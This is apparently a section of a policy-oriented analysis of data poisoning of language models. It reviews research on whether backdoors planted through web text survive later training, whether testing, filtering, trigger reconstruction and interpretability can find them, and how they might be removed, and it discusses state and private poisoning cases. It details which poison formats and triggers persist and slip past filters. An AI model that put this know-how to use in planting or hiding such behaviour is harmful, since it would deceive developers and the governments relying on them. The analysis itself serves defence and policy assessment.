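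Some developers train on text written by a rival's model, and the rival could in principle poison that text. The number-list experiment by Clarke and colleagues, described in the previous section, showed that innocent-looking output can carry a hidden behaviour from one model to another. But the second model in that experiment was a fresh copy of the first. A company that trains on a rival's output usually starts from a different model, so the result is only weak evidence that this kind of poisoning would work.

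### What states have proposed, and what they have done

In the Lieber Institute's *Data Poisoning as a Covert Weapon* (2025), Major Aaron Conti, a US Army lawyer expressing personal views, urges the United States to poison the military AI systems of adversaries such as China and Russia. Conti's examples include drones that mistake American vehicles for something else and reconnaissance systems that misread terrain. The article calls a hidden backdoor that works only under specific conditions "the ultimate goal", and argues that American law on covert action already allows such operations. (Whether international law does is a separate matter.)

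This shows that a serving officer finds the idea attractive enough to defend in public, but not that the United States has adopted it. Conti also doesn't propose anything like what X does. Conti argues that an engineer recruited inside the adversary's programme would give the best chance of success, and favours placing agents in foreign laboratories, universities and military contractors. A state with a capable intelligence service has better options than planting text in comment sections. The public web may appeal more to states and groups without such a service, or to anyone who values a method that thousands of others could have used.

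Poison on the public web is also hard to target. Any developer's crawler may collect it, including those of X's allies and, if X is a state, its own companies. X can't choose which models learn from the text, so it can target the poison only through the trigger. Conti wants operations to spare civilian systems and suggests triggers that work only in clearly military situations. A state that wanted to sabotage B's software might accept that other models would learn from the text too, since a trigger tied to B's government would have little effect on anyone else.

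*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) argues that a state which fears a rival is about to gain a decisive lead in AI may consider sabotage, or even attacks on data centres. Such a state wants to stop or slow the rival's whole programme, and a few hundred poisoned documents would do too little general damage for that. But a backdoor might still work if the saboteur revealed it at the right moment, because the rival could then no longer trust its model.

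Hershkovitz writes that states "use data poisoning" to undermine confidence in AI-assisted intelligence. The sources for this passage include an article in which Conti argues that a state should do so. Hershkovitz also reports that investigators have traced several recent poisoning incidents to contractors and other proxies, but cites mostly technical papers about how such attacks could happen. Neither passage is good evidence that a state has poisoned anyone's model.

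The best-known attempt involving a state is probably the Pravda network, a Russian-linked operation that places propaganda on the open web, including in several language editions of Wikipedia. Hershkovitz describes it as a state-directed effort to shape the data AI models learn from. If so, a state or its supporters have already done the first part of what X does. It is much less certain that the text has changed any model. Hershkovitz writes only that it "may later be scraped" into training data or turn up through search.

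Those two outcomes are easy to confuse, as they were in the Qwen case. Switching off the chatbot's search tool would help to separate them, but a tester would also need to rule out other sources of the same claim, since Russian state media publish many such claims themselves. Propaganda does tend to survive rewriting. But if a model learned it, the result would be a visible political slant, not the hidden behaviour that B's certificate is meant to cover.

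Hershkovitz also mentions Wikipedia editing networks, linked to a department of the Chinese Communist Party, that paid freelancers to shift the wording of articles. The source is a BBC report from 2021, before chatbots were in wide use, so the edits were presumably meant for human readers.

### Private actors, and the lack of a confirmed case

Poisoning by private individuals is better documented than poisoning by states. In 2016, Twitter users bombarded Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that learned from its conversations, with racist and inflammatory messages. Within 16 hours Tay was producing similar messages, and Microsoft shut it down. The attack succeeded, but everybody could see the result, and it needed no trigger.

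If Banerjee and Aarne are right that the case of Pliny the Liberator and DeepSeek R1 was genuine poisoning, it comes closer to the scenario of States A and B, because one person, who made no secret of it, managed it with no access to the company. A government that finds a planted behaviour in a model should therefore not assume that only another government could have put it there.

Some artists poison their own images with a tool called Nightshade, so that a model trained on them without permission learns the wrong things. Hershkovitz counts this as both protest and protection of property. Other possible attackers include companies that want to damage a competitor's product and criminals who want a bank's fraud detection to overlook certain payments. These motives are plausible, and criminals at least would have good reason to keep a success quiet.

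Hershkovitz presents four cases as real-world poisoning, and none is a confirmed case of one state planting a backdoor in another state's model. The four are Tay, the Pravda network, the work by Carlini and colleagues on expired domains and Wikipedia, and a study of a model that predicts doses of a blood thinner. The last two are demonstrations by researchers. Carlini and colleagues wrote in 2023 that they knew of no real attack on a web-scale training set.

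The lack of a public case is only weak evidence that no state has tried. Banerjee, writing about sabotage in general, points out that the most successful operations are the ones nobody hears about, because victims do not like to admit that their systems were compromised and attackers have no reason to advertise. Successful poisoning of web text could be even less likely to become public, because the victim and the attacker may both be unaware that it worked.

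## Whether a planted behaviour survives later training

Suppose Party X's documents get past the filters and the model learns the behaviour. The company in State A will keep training the model, which may weaken or remove the behaviour even though nobody knows it is there. A planted behaviour persists if it still appears after this later training. Zhang and colleagues applied a loose standard, counting an attack as persistent if it had any measurable effect after post-training, so a backdoor that works once in a hundred attempts could count.

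Later training can mean continued pretraining on clean text, ordinary post-training on clean data by a developer who doesn't suspect a backdoor, or training specifically to remove a suspected backdoor. A planted behaviour can survive one of these but not another.

### More clean pretraining

Souly and colleagues poisoned Pythia models until the trigger made them switch to German nearly every time, then continued pretraining on clean text alone. In one run, they gave a nearly finished model five batches of poison and let it complete the last thousand or so steps of its original schedule. The trigger's success rate fell slowly and roughly logarithmically, which means that each further drop of the same size takes several times as much clean text as the one before.

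The way the researchers had mixed in the poison also affected the decline, but they could identify no pattern. One backdoor faded faster than another at first but was the stronger of the two 3,000 steps later.

Further pretraining on clean text also made accidental discovery of the backdoor less likely, which would suit X. Just after poisoning, the models sometimes switched language when they saw a string that merely resembled the trigger. A little clean pretraining mostly stopped this, long before the backdoor itself had faded.

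X's documents would probably be scattered through the training set, so little clean pretraining would follow the last of them. If the developer later trains on a newer crawl, it may also contain new poison. Halder and colleagues developed a theory of general damage to a model, in which further training removes part of the old damage while any poison in the new data adds more.

### An agent that kept its backdoor

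Hu and colleagues carried out the fullest test of clean post-training. They trained models with the Qwen3 design and 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion weights from scratch on 100 billion tokens each, and poisoned only the data for this stage. They then used supervised fine-tuning on about 144,000 examples of command-line work, general conversation and safe answers. Next they applied direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model to favour the better of two answers, using 9,369 pairs chosen for safety. Finally, they used reinforcement learning on 200 command-line tasks that a program could mark.

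The table shows results for the file-path trigger when poison made up 0.1% of the pretraining data. Each figure is the average of three training runs, with the lowest and highest values in brackets.

| Model size (weights) | Prompts with at least one success in 32 attempts | Success rate for a single attempt |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 13.1% (0.5–30.6%) | 0.7% (0.0–1.7%) |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9% (24.4–83.5%) | 10.9% (1.5–25.7%) |
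| 4 billion | 92.7% (87.9–96.7%) | 50.9% (37.2–61.8%) |

The chance that a particular job goes wrong is about one in two (50.9%) for the largest agent and one in 140 for the smallest. The 92.7% is higher because one success in 32 attempts was enough for a prompt to count. The backdoor evidently works readily on some requests and hardly at all on others. If every attempt had an independent 50.9% chance of success, practically every prompt would have produced one within 32 attempts, but about 7% never did.

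Post-training made the backdoor work more often. Straight after pretraining, the largest model produced the command for an average of 30.2% of prompts in 32 attempts, with one run at 1.3% and another at 85.0%. The average was low because the model had not yet learned the format of a conversation. It rose to 92.0% after fine-tuning, and was 91.3% after DPO and 92.7% after reinforcement learning. Unpoisoned models that went through the same post-training never produced the command.

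The rare-string trigger worked far less often, at 10.5% in 32 attempts and 1.8% in one. But the two tests used different kinds of request. In the file-path test, users asked the agent to set something up, and running a script from elsewhere is a fairly natural response to that. The researchers excluded such requests from the rare-string test. When they repeated the rare-string tasks without the trigger, the command almost disappeared. However, they report no matching check in which the poisoned agents received setup requests naming another company's path. Part of the gap may therefore come from the requests, and it is unclear how closely the backdoor is limited to its intended victim.

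### Why stated rules outlasted examples

Hu and colleagues compared two kinds of poison. One was a set of sample conversations in which the assistant answered the trigger with the command. The other was ordinary technical prose that stated as fact that the trigger called for the command. In the largest agent with the file-path trigger, the sample conversations left a success rate of 3.2% in 32 attempts and 0.1% in a single attempt. All the figures in the table come from the prose poison.

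Their suggested explanation is that examples teach a way of responding, which post-training overwrites because it consists largely of new examples of how to respond. A stated rule teaches something more like a belief about what a situation requires. Nothing in clean post-training corrects that belief, and the model can act on it even in a conversation format that was absent from the poisoned data.

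This is plausible, but the researchers did not test it directly. The sample conversations also imitated the formats of other developers' chatbots, so what the models learned from them may not have carried over. But the difference in format cannot fully explain the result, because Zhang and colleagues also used sample conversations in unfamiliar formats, and after post-training some of their models still answered up to 100% of triggered prompts with gibberish.

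### How much poison it took

The results in the table used about 500,000 poisoned documents. Hu and colleagues also tried fewer documents in the largest model, using the rare string and one run for each amount. With 50,000 documents, the final agent produced the command at least once in 32 attempts for 0.8% of prompts. With 2,500, it did so for 1.4% of prompts, and it produced the command in 0.07% of individual attempts.

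The 1.4% rate is 14 of 1,000 prompts, and the 0.07% rate is about 22 of 32,000 responses. The agent never produced the command on the same tasks without the trigger, so some of the planted behaviour had survived. But the smaller dose gave the higher rate, which suggests that the difference is noise. With 2,500 documents, no behaviour tied to the file-path trigger survived in the two smaller agents, and nobody tested that combination in the largest.

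In one attack, 250 documents made base models produce gibberish before any post-training. In another, the command-running backdoor that clearly survived later training took 2,000 times as many documents. Because the attacks were different, these results do not yet show that 250 documents can plant a backdoor that survives.

The two findings come closest to each other when the planted behaviour is gibberish output. Zhang and colleagues planted this behaviour with a million poisoned tokens, or about 600 documents of the length that Souly and colleagues used, and it still worked after fine-tuning and DPO. An outsider might therefore plant a lasting nuisance with fewer than a thousand documents, at least in models of up to 7 billion weights. This estimate does not extend to sabotage of B's software.

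### When clean post-training removed the behaviour

The harmful-request backdoor that Zhang and colleagues planted in pretraining did not survive safety training. The trigger still had an effect, but often it only made the answers incoherent. Souly and colleagues removed nearly all of Pythia's German backdoor with 2,000 examples of German questions answered in English. About 100 such examples cut the backdoor's success rate in GPT-3.5-turbo to below 30%. They did not use the trigger in this training, but they had to know which behaviour to train against, as a developer does when teaching a model to refuse harmful requests.

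*Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training*, by Sanderson and colleagues, reports a similar result for backdoors planted during fine-tuning. The researchers trained four models of 1.7 to 8 billion weights to comply with harmful requests when a trigger was present. Before preference training, ninety poisoned examples were enough to make the trigger work more than 90% of the time. Clean preference training then cut that rate to nearly zero at every size, whether it used DPO or PPO, an older method that relies on a separate model to score answers.

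Sanderson and colleagues believe that clean preference training deactivates a backdoor without eliminating it. Their evidence is that poisoning the PPO scoring data had almost no effect alone, but worked on the larger models when the fine-tuning data was also poisoned. In those runs, however, the poisoned preference training replaced the clean training instead of following it. When they put a clean DPO stage between the poisoned fine-tuning and the later poisoning, the backdoor did not return, so the clean stage may have removed more of it than "deactivated" suggests.

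Graf and colleagues planted a preference for one company over another in models of 65 million to 1.3 billion weights, and this preference also faded. When poison made up 0.1% of the pretraining tokens, it shifted every base model's preference by 19 to 21 percentage points. After clean fine-tuning on chat and safety data, the shift fell from 18.6 to 7.4 points in the smallest model (40% remained) and from 19.0 to 2.6 points in the largest (14% remained). In a model half the size of the largest, only 0.9 points remained. The test used 20 held-out comparisons for each pair of companies, so the small differences mean little, but the general decline is clear.

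A company that builds on somebody else's model faces a stronger attacker. In *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training*, Zhan, Lyu and colleagues (2026) planted a credential-stealing backdoor directly in three coding models, then trained them as an unsuspecting buyer would. They tested each model once on each of 100 triggered prompts. Clean fine-tuning cut the backdoor's success rate from 100% to 8%, 20% and 7% in models of 3, 7 and 30 billion weights. Reinforcement learning then left it almost unchanged, at 7%, 20% and 8%.

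Zhan and colleagues could also prepare the backdoor to survive the buyer's training before handing the model over. This raised the final rate in the 7-billion-weight model from 20% to 76%. X could not do this because it requires control of the model's weights, but a foreign developer of an open-weight model could. Zhan and colleagues' attack on the largest model was less convincing as espionage, because a buyer would surely notice the drop in performance. That model solved 33.7% of a standard set of software problems before they planted the backdoor and 6.7% afterwards.

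### Sleeper agents

Much of the worry about persistence comes from *Sleeper Agents* (2024), in which Evan Hubinger and colleagues fine-tuned models from Anthropic's Claude family to misbehave when a trigger appeared. One behaviour, writing code with security holes, is close to what State B fears. This behaviour survived standard safety training, and backdoors were more persistent in larger models and in models that reasoned in a hidden scratchpad.

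Hubinger and colleagues studied a different threat, however. They planted the behaviour themselves, after pretraining, with a large amount of malicious fine-tuning data. They wanted to know whether safety training would remove a deceptive behaviour from a model that already had one, not whether an outsider could plant it. Zhang and colleagues question whether an attacker would realistically have access to a model between pretraining and safety training. An insider or the supplier of the base model might, but X would not. The Hubinger experiment is good evidence that code sabotage can survive safety training, but it doesn't show whether text on the web could plant it.

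### Do larger models keep more?

Hu and colleagues expect the danger to be at least as great in the largest commercial models, because their attack grew stronger as model size increased and showed no sign of levelling off. Other experiments give little support for a general rule that such attacks grow stronger with model size.

| Experiment | Stage poisoned | Behaviour | Weights | Effect of size after clean post-training |
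|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hu and colleagues | Pretraining | Running a command | 0.6–4 billion | Much stronger in larger models |
| Zhang and colleagues | Pretraining | Four attacks | 0.6–7 billion | Larger models leaked more of their instructions; otherwise no clear pattern |
| Graf and colleagues | Pretraining | Preferring a company | 0.065–1.3 billion | Larger models kept less |
| Sanderson and colleagues | Fine-tuning | Complying with harmful requests | 1.7–8 billion | Nearly zero at every size |
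| Zhan and colleagues | Supplied model | Stealing credentials | 3–30 billion | No steady pattern |

*Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs* (2025) reports that one type of backdoor survived clean-up training less well in a larger model. It kept up to 91% of its effect in a model with 0.5 billion weights, but only 4% in a version three times the size. Another type, made by editing the weights, lasted better as models grew.

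Some of the conflict may come from what the researchers measured. Graf and colleagues could compare the same preference before and after fine-tuning. It began at about the same strength in every model, so the larger models did lose more of it. Hu and colleagues could not make that comparison because their base models could not yet hold a conversation. Their larger models may have kept more of the backdoor, or may have learned it better initially. After fine-tuning, the remaining stages changed little at any model size. Larger models may both learn and lose planted behaviours more quickly.

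The experiments also differed in how much training text each model received. Graf and colleagues gave larger models more text, so when 0.1% of it was poisoned, the largest model was trained on about 20 times as many poisoned tokens as the smallest, yet it kept less of the planted behaviour. Hu and colleagues gave every model the same text and the same amount of poison, so only model size varied. The smallest model received 167 training tokens per weight and the largest received 25, a ratio that commercial developers often exceed.

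The kind of behaviour probably matters too. Safety training directly contradicts compliance with harmful requests, and it removed that behaviour in two of the experiments. Little in Hu and colleagues' post-training would have contradicted their planted rule. This difference could explain those results, but it doesn't fit two others. The gibberish backdoor survived even though every sensible answer in post-training contradicts gibberish, and the preference for Boeing faded even though hardly anything in a chat dataset contradicts it.

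*Alignment Pretraining* (2026) reports that models pretrained on more favourable text about AI remained better behaved than others after identical post-training on 2.15 million conversations and 270,000 preference pairs. This effect involved no trigger. A preference without a trigger may still be easier to remove than a backdoor, because training can correct it in any conversation, while a backdoor stays inactive until its trigger appears.

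The stage at which a model is poisoned does not determine whether the behaviour survives either, since Hubinger and colleagues' backdoors came from fine-tuning and lasted, while Zhang and colleagues' harmful-request backdoor came from pretraining and did not. Like Hu and colleagues, Zhang and colleagues used the same amount of text, share of poison and post-training for every model size, but they saw a clear effect of size in only one of their four attacks. Many developers also train on high-quality text between pretraining and post-training, a stage known as midtraining, and Hu and colleagues say its effect on poison is unknown. The company in State A therefore cannot assume that its model is too large to be at risk or that ordinary post-training has removed the behaviour, nor can X assume that the behaviour is still there.

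For the sabotage on B's list, I would give more weight to the trigger and the behaviour than to size. The trigger is a subject, work for B's government, so it is closer to an ordinary file path than to a rare string, and it might never come up in the company's post-training data. Automatic checks that reward working code might not penalise a security hole.

### Training aimed at removal

*Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* (2026) describes a method for removing a backdoor that a developer suspects but has not identified. The developer fine-tunes the model to give a harmless response to a newly chosen trigger, hoping to displace the original backdoor, and then trains the new backdoor away. Over 115 experiments, the first step erased about 56% of the original backdoors and the second removed almost all the rest. The original backdoor never survived when the developer happened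 to choose the same type of trigger as the attacker.

Backdoors were harder to remove when the researchers installed up to four together. The first step then erased only about 36% of them, but training away one whose trigger was known also removed 52 of the 60 others. All of these backdoors were in fine-tuned agents, so the method might work less well against behaviour learned in pretraining.

*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* points to another method, targeted latent adversarial training, which disturbs a model's internal calculations to provoke bad behaviour and then trains the model to behave well despite the disturbance. In the models tested, it made removal of the planted behaviour more effective, even when the defender did not know the trigger. *Removing the NEEDLE in the Haystack* (2026) assumes that the defender knows the trigger and can use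 it at will, so its method would help A only after the trigger had been discovered.

In all these experiments the researchers knew the trigger, so they could test whether the backdoor was gone. A's company could run the same training as a precaution, but without knowing the trigger it could not run that test. Its model would behave normally before and after the training, even if the backdoor remained.

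## What the developer could find out by testing, filtering and inspection

The company in State A cannot count on later training to remove X's backdoor, so it has to look for it. If it finds nothing, either it did not look hard enough or no known method would have worked. In both cases the company doesn't know about the backdoor and A signs in good faith, but the difference matters once states argue about blame. Most people would blame a developer for skipping an easy test, but not for missing something nobody knew how to find. What a developer can be expected to find also changes as detection methods improve. Microsoft researchers published a practical scanner for one common type of backdoor in February 2026, so a developer that missed such a backdoor in 2025 has an excuse that it would not have now.

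### Why ordinary tests miss a backdoor

Developers mostly test a model on the kinds of requests they expect from users. If none of these requests contains the trigger, a poisoned model does as well as a clean one. Hu and colleagues found no drop in their poisoned agents' capability scores.

Guessing the trigger is impractical if it is a random string. A trigger of three tokens from a vocabulary of 100,000 could be any of 100,000³, or 10¹⁵, sequences. A million random guesses would cover about a billionth of them, and trying them all at a million a second would take about 32 years.

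This is a little too pessimistic, because part of a trigger is sometimes enough. In *The Trigger in the Haystack*, Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026) tested fragments of a five-token trigger. In a model with 270 million weights, a single token set off the backdoor about half the time. A model with 8 billion weights often responded to three or more tokens, and a third model responded to fragments less readily. If any one of three trigger tokens were enough, about one random sequence in 11,000 would contain one, and a million tries would set off the backdoor about 90 times. If two were needed, the chance of setting it off even once in a million tries would be about one in 550. Responses to partial triggers may also be rarer in a model that X has poisoned, since Souly and colleagues found that a little clean pretraining mostly stopped them.

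The arithmetic is different when the trigger is a subject. State B has listed the behaviour it fears, which is weaker code when the work is for B's government. The company can therefore give the model the same programming tasks with and without signs that the customer is B's government, and compare the number of security holes. CrowdStrike tested DeepSeek-R1 in much the same way, using politically sensitive subjects. If 10% of the pieces of code normally had a security hole and the backdoor doubled that rate, comparing about 200 pieces from each set would reveal the difference four times out of five, at the usual 5% significance level.

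This takes little effort, and a company that had B's list and did not try it could hardly claim that the fault was impossible to find. But X might have chosen something narrower, such as the name of one ministry's internal software. If the company had never heard of that software, it would again have to guess.

### What a clean pass is worth

How far a clean result should reassure anyone depends on how many backdoors the test would catch. Let p be the chance, before testing, that the model has a backdoor, and d the share of such backdoors that the test detects. If the test never gives a false alarm, Bayes's rule puts the chance of a backdoor after a clean pass at

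p(1 − d) / [p(1 − d) + (1 − p)].

Suppose p, the chance before testing that the model has a backdoor, is 2%, a figure chosen only for illustration. If the test catches 5% of backdoors, a clean pass lowers that chance only to about 1.9%. If it catches 90%, the chance falls to about 0.2%. Repeating a weak test many times doesn't help if it misses the same backdoors each time.

Nobody knows d for backdoors like X's. Researchers measure it on backdoors they planted themselves, usually of a few standard types. Suppose the company thinks its test is equally likely to catch 90% or only 5% of the backdoors an outsider would plant. A clean pass then leaves about a 1.1% chance that the model has a backdoor, roughly halfway between the results for the two detection rates.

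False alarms have little effect on the value of a negative result, but they make a positive result hard to interpret. If 20 of 1,000 models had backdoors, a test that catches 90% of backdoored models and wrongly flags 5% of clean ones would flag 18 backdoored models and 49 clean ones. Only 27% of the flagged models would have backdoors.

### Filtering the training data

The most direct defence is to remove poisoned documents before training. A filter scores each document, and the developer discards the suspicious ones. False alarms matter little for this purpose, because a developer can lose a few per cent of its clean text without much harm.

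False alarms matter a great deal if the developer wants to know whether anyone has poisoned the data. The largest training set that Souly and colleagues used had 260 billion tokens, or about 155 million documents if all were as long as the poisoned ones. A filter with a 5% false-alarm rate would flag about 7.7 million clean documents along with at most 250 poisoned ones. An attacker can also get past a good filter by posting more poisoned documents. If the filter catches 99% of them, 250 out of 25,000 will still get through.

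*Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026) tested two common filters on poisoned examples in fine-tuning data. One discards text that a small language model finds hard to predict, on the theory that triggers look odd. With false alarms held to 5%, it caught 2.8% of the poisoned examples in one dataset and none in two others. The poison was easier to predict than the clean text, with a median perplexity of 59 against 233 in one dataset. The other filter flags examples on which a partly trained model makes large errors. It did no better, because the model had learned the poison quickly. Filters that looked for unusually low scores would have done much better, but a developer would have to know in advance that the poison would score low.

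*GradSentry* (2026) calculates the change that each training example would make to the model's weights and measures how evenly that change spreads over different directions. It caught every poisoned example in every setting tested. A rival filter missed some poisoned examples but had a better overall score in several cases, which implies that GradSentry wrongly flagged more clean examples in those cases.

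This is the best filtering result, but it comes from fine-tuning, where datasets are small. Calculating a separate correction for every document in a pretraining corpus would take roughly as much computing as the training itself. Poisoned pretraining documents may also look different from poisoned fine-tuning examples. Hu and colleagues' most effective documents were ordinary technical prose, which they point out has no conversation format for a filter to detect.

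### Rewriting it

A developer can instead have a language model rewrite all the training text, hoping to remove triggers and harmful content. Graf and colleagues' paraphrasing test, described earlier, removed most odd strings but left most claims in place.

In *Be Kind, Rewrite*, Halloran and Bhatt (2026) improve on plain rewriting by showing the rewriting model several harmless texts that resemble the one it is rewriting. They fine-tuned four models of 1 to 8 billion weights on data poisoned with five different attacks. With no defence, an average of 74.6% of triggered prompts drew a harmful answer, apparently with one attempt per prompt. Rewriting cut this to 40.2%, and adding the harmless texts cut it to 30.7%, with a range of 16.5% to 44.6% across models. They also prove that the added texts make a harmless rewrite more likely, but not by how much.

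Rewriting took fairly little extra time, increasing the total for training and use from 4.7 to 6.5 minutes in one test. CleanGen, a defence that checks the model's words as it produces them, took 33.7 minutes and left an average attack success rate of 49.0%.

Because the method treats every document alike, it flags none as suspect, and the developer doesn't learn whether any were poisoned. It also requires extra computing and may remove detail, although Halloran and Bhatt report no loss on ordinary language tasks. An attack success rate of 30.7% is too high to call a model clean, and the poison in these experiments was openly harmful. A document from X might be a bland maintenance note on how to configure software for a certain ministry, and a rewriting model would be unlikely to change its meaning.

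### Reconstructing the trigger from the finished model

Bullwinkel and colleagues' scanner looks for the trigger in the model's own output, so it doesn't have to guess blindly. Backdoored models tend to memorise the poisoned examples they trained on. The scanner feeds the model only the marker that normally comes before a user's message and collects 510 continuations, each with different sampling settings. Many of these are pieces of training data. The scanner then picks out recurring fragments and cuts them into candidate triggers.

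It then places each candidate in front of ordinary prompts and looks for three signs of a real trigger. The model's output tends to become more predictable and less like its normal answers. The trigger also tends to disturb attention, the mechanism by which a model draws on one token while processing another, so that the trigger's tokens attend to each other and the rest of the prompt largely does not attend to them. Finally, it tests whether any of the ten candidates with the strongest signs actually changes the model's behaviour.

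The researchers tried this on 47 backdoored models with up to 14 billion weights. It detected 36 of the 41 that had learned to repeat a fixed phrase and five of the six that had learned to write insecure code. In one of those five, the reconstructed string looked nothing like the real trigger but still more than doubled the rate of insecure code. It raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, but with so few models the true false-alarm rate could be as high as 20%.

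Most misses happened because the trigger was not among the recurring fragments or did not make the final ten. The final check also needs a way to score the suspected behaviour, and the researchers used a different score for each of their two behaviours. This is less of a problem for the company in State A, because it can use B's list to decide which behaviours to score.

X's trigger is the bigger problem. The scanner looks for fixed strings, and Bullwinkel and colleagues say that triggers which vary with context are beyond its scope. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested the scanner's basic premise on a backdoor triggered by obsessive talk about Harry Potter. Of 512 passages that the model produced without a prompt, only one related to Harry Potter, and it would not have worked as a trigger. The paper's own scoring method ranked this passage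 second, between two meaningless numerical ones, so the method might narrow a search but would also produce false leads.

The scanner might also do worse on poison from pretraining, but nobody has tested this. X's documents would be a few hundred among many millions and would probably be prose, so a marker that introduces a conversation may not get the model to reproduce them.

*ToxScreen* sets up something close to a blind audit, in which the auditor has a poisoned model's weights but not its training data and must recover the trigger. Ranking candidate strings by how often they produced the bad behaviour identified the trigger wherever the backdoor worked well, but this method requires the trigger to be among the candidates. Three methods that use the model's gradients to build a string gradually never recovered the trigger. They settled on generic strings that get past a model's safeguards.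 Finding such a string reveals a weakness in the model, but is not evidence that anyone poisoned it.

### Looking inside the model

Interpretability research studies a model's internal calculations instead of its answers. *LLM Forensics* (2026) used sparse autoencoders, which break these calculations into thousands of separate features, to study backdoors that made models switch from English to French or German. Some features indicated almost perfectly whether a prompt contained the trigger. Disabling these features did not necessarily stop the language switch, but disabling certain others did.

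*Backdoor Unlearning Generalization* (Bouger, Lasnier and colleagues, 2026) examines models from the Gaperon family, whose makers deliberately planted backdoors during pretraining so that others could study them. The researchers already knew the trigger, so they could compare prompts with and without it. A developer who doesn't know the trigger would face the same thousands of features without knowing which to examine. Bouger and colleagues also cite evidence that the trigger in these models works largely through the parts that normally control the output language. If that is typical, an inspector can't find a backdoor just by looking for a component with no legitimate purpose.

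Another approach compares the model before and after a round of fine-tuning. In *Can an LLM Find a Backdoor by Reading a Model's Weights?* (2026), a program condenses the change in the weights into one page, and a language model reviews the page for signs of a backdoor. In a small experiment on models with 270 million and 1 billion weights, the reviewer correctly described all nine backdoors in each and flagged none of the 27 clean updates. It relied on the few lines that showed the backdoor's rule, and flagged at most one of the nine when those lines were deleted.

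The method did less well in the paper's main experiment, missing seven backdoors and raising 12 false alarms. Five of the misses came from updates with just 4% poison, where the page had only one or two telling lines. The method could help a company that fine-tunes somebody else's model and worries about its own data. It would not help with poison in pretraining, because there is no earlier clean version to compare against.

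### Disabling a backdoor without finding it

In November 2026, Antipov's *Ваш ИИ может быть заминирован* ("Your AI may be booby-trapped"), published on the Russian site SecurityLab, described three ways to disable hidden backdoors. One cleans adapters, the small sets of extra weights that developers add to a finished model when they fine-tune it. It finds the directions that carry the backdoor's influence and removes them mathematically, which cut the backdoor's success rate from nearly 100% to below 10%. Another adds several blocks to the model before fine-tuning and steers any malicious behaviour into one of them, which the developer then switches off. In most tests, this cut the success rate from 100% to between 0% and 10%.

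The third is the most relevant to A because it starts from a finished model and needs neither the trigger nor a clean copy. In *Purifying Generative LLMs from Backdoors without Prior Knowledge or Clean Reference*, Li and Kim (2026) make six copies of the suspect model and plant a different backdoor in each. For each copy, they also train a twin on the same clean data without the backdoor, then subtract the twin's weights from the copy's to isolate the change due to the backdoor. Parts of the model that change strongly and in the same direction in all six cases probably link triggers to behaviours in general. Li and Kim reset those parts, between 3% and 8% of the relevant channels in the two models below, and repair the damage with 200 clean examples.

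The table gives the average success rate over five types of attack when the defender has access to all the weights.

| Planted behaviour | Model size (weights) | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changing the sentiment of answers | 7 billion | 28.2% | 2.1% |
| Changing the sentiment of answers | 13 billion | 52.4% | 3.2% |
| Refusing ordinary requests | 7 billion | 82.0% | 6.7% |
| Refusing ordinary requests | 13 billion | 84.8% | 26.5% |

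The last row is a reason not to rely on the method for larger models, though two sizes are too few to show a trend. The treatment also reduced ability somewhat. One of the smaller models solved 17.6% of a set of school mathematics problems after treatment, compared with 23.0% for a model that had never had a backdoor.

Bouger and colleagues offer the best evidence that something similar could work on pretraining poison. They planted backdoors in six models of 1 to 8 billion weights, trained each model to ignore one trigger, then tested the other triggers on 1,000 passages, with one attempt at each. Removing one backdoor often disabled several more, but the same training on clean text alone did not. In the larger Gaperon model, removing a backdoor the researchers had added later also weakened the two from pretraining. This gives some support to the decontamination method from the previous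 section, in which a developer plants a backdoor of its own and then removes it.

Backdoors that produced one fixed sentence mostly survived this treatment. Every trigger in the study was also a sequence of three rare words, so the models may have learned to ignore such sequences. That would not stop a trigger like "work for B's government".

Removal results also depend heavily on the backdoors researchers choose. *TARE* (2026) applied the same fine-tuning defence to two sets of backdoors, one from a standard benchmark and one its researchers had installed themselves. After the defence, the backdoors' average success rate was 1.5% in the first set and 36.9% in the second. Another defence failed in all 14 attempts, then worked in 13 once the researchers found a mistake in their setup. They could find it because they knew the trigger, which the company in State A does not.

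The company can try to disable backdoors in every model, whether or not it suspects one, so false alarms are not a problem in the usual sense. If the treatment worked on 90% of backdoors, it would lower a 2% chance that a model has a working backdoor to 0.2%, about as much as a clean pass on a test that catches 90%. But most of the evidence for these methods comes from backdoors that researchers planted by fine-tuning.

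| Method | Stage at which the tested backdoors entered | What the user of the method must have |
|---|---|---|
| Filtering (*GradSentry*) | Fine-tuning | The training data |
| Rewriting (Halloran and Bhatt) | Fine-tuning | The training data and a stock of harmless texts |
| Reconstructing triggers (Bullwinkel and colleagues) | Fine-tuning | The weights and a score for the behaviour |
| Reviewing weight changes (*Can an LLM Find a Backdoor by Reading a Model's Weights?*) | Fine-tuning | The weights before and after |
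| Sparse autoencoders (*LLM Forensics*) | Pretraining | The weights and the trigger |
| Resetting shared parts (Li and Kim) | Fine-tuning | The weights and some clean data |
| Removing a substitute backdoor (Bouger and colleagues) | Pretraining and continued pretraining | The weights and clean text |

### Proofs that some backdoors are undetectable

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proves that undetectable backdoors can exist when the attacker trains the model. In its example, a bank hires a dishonest firm to train a model for approving loans, and the firm wants to be able to get any application approved by changing a few details of it. The company might cite this proof to say that no test could have found X's backdoor, but the proof is about a different attacker.

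In the first construction, the firm adds a check for a digital signature, a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce. An application with a valid signature hidden in its details gets whatever answer the firm wants. Someone who can only submit applications and read the answers cannot feasibly find even one that the altered model answers differently from the original. This holds for any model, and further training of the usual kind may not remove the backdoor.

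In the second case, the bank can also inspect the weights and the training data. The firm follows the agreed training procedure exactly but tampers with the random numbers that the procedure starts from. To distinguish the resulting model from an honestly trained one, the bank would have to solve a mathematical problem that cryptographers believe is intractable. Goldwasser and colleagues proved this only for certain simple models, which are very different from modern language models.

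Both constructions require control of the training process or of the finished model. X controls only some of the training text, so X can't insert a signature check or choose the random numbers. Goldwasser and colleagues thought that data poisoning would probably fail to meet their standard. The proofs give B more reason to worry about A, or about a foreign supplier whose open-weight model A's company has built on, than about X. Among other remedies, Goldwasser and colleagues discuss having the customer supply the random numbers and check the computation, but they concede that this is much harder when the trainer also provides the expertise.

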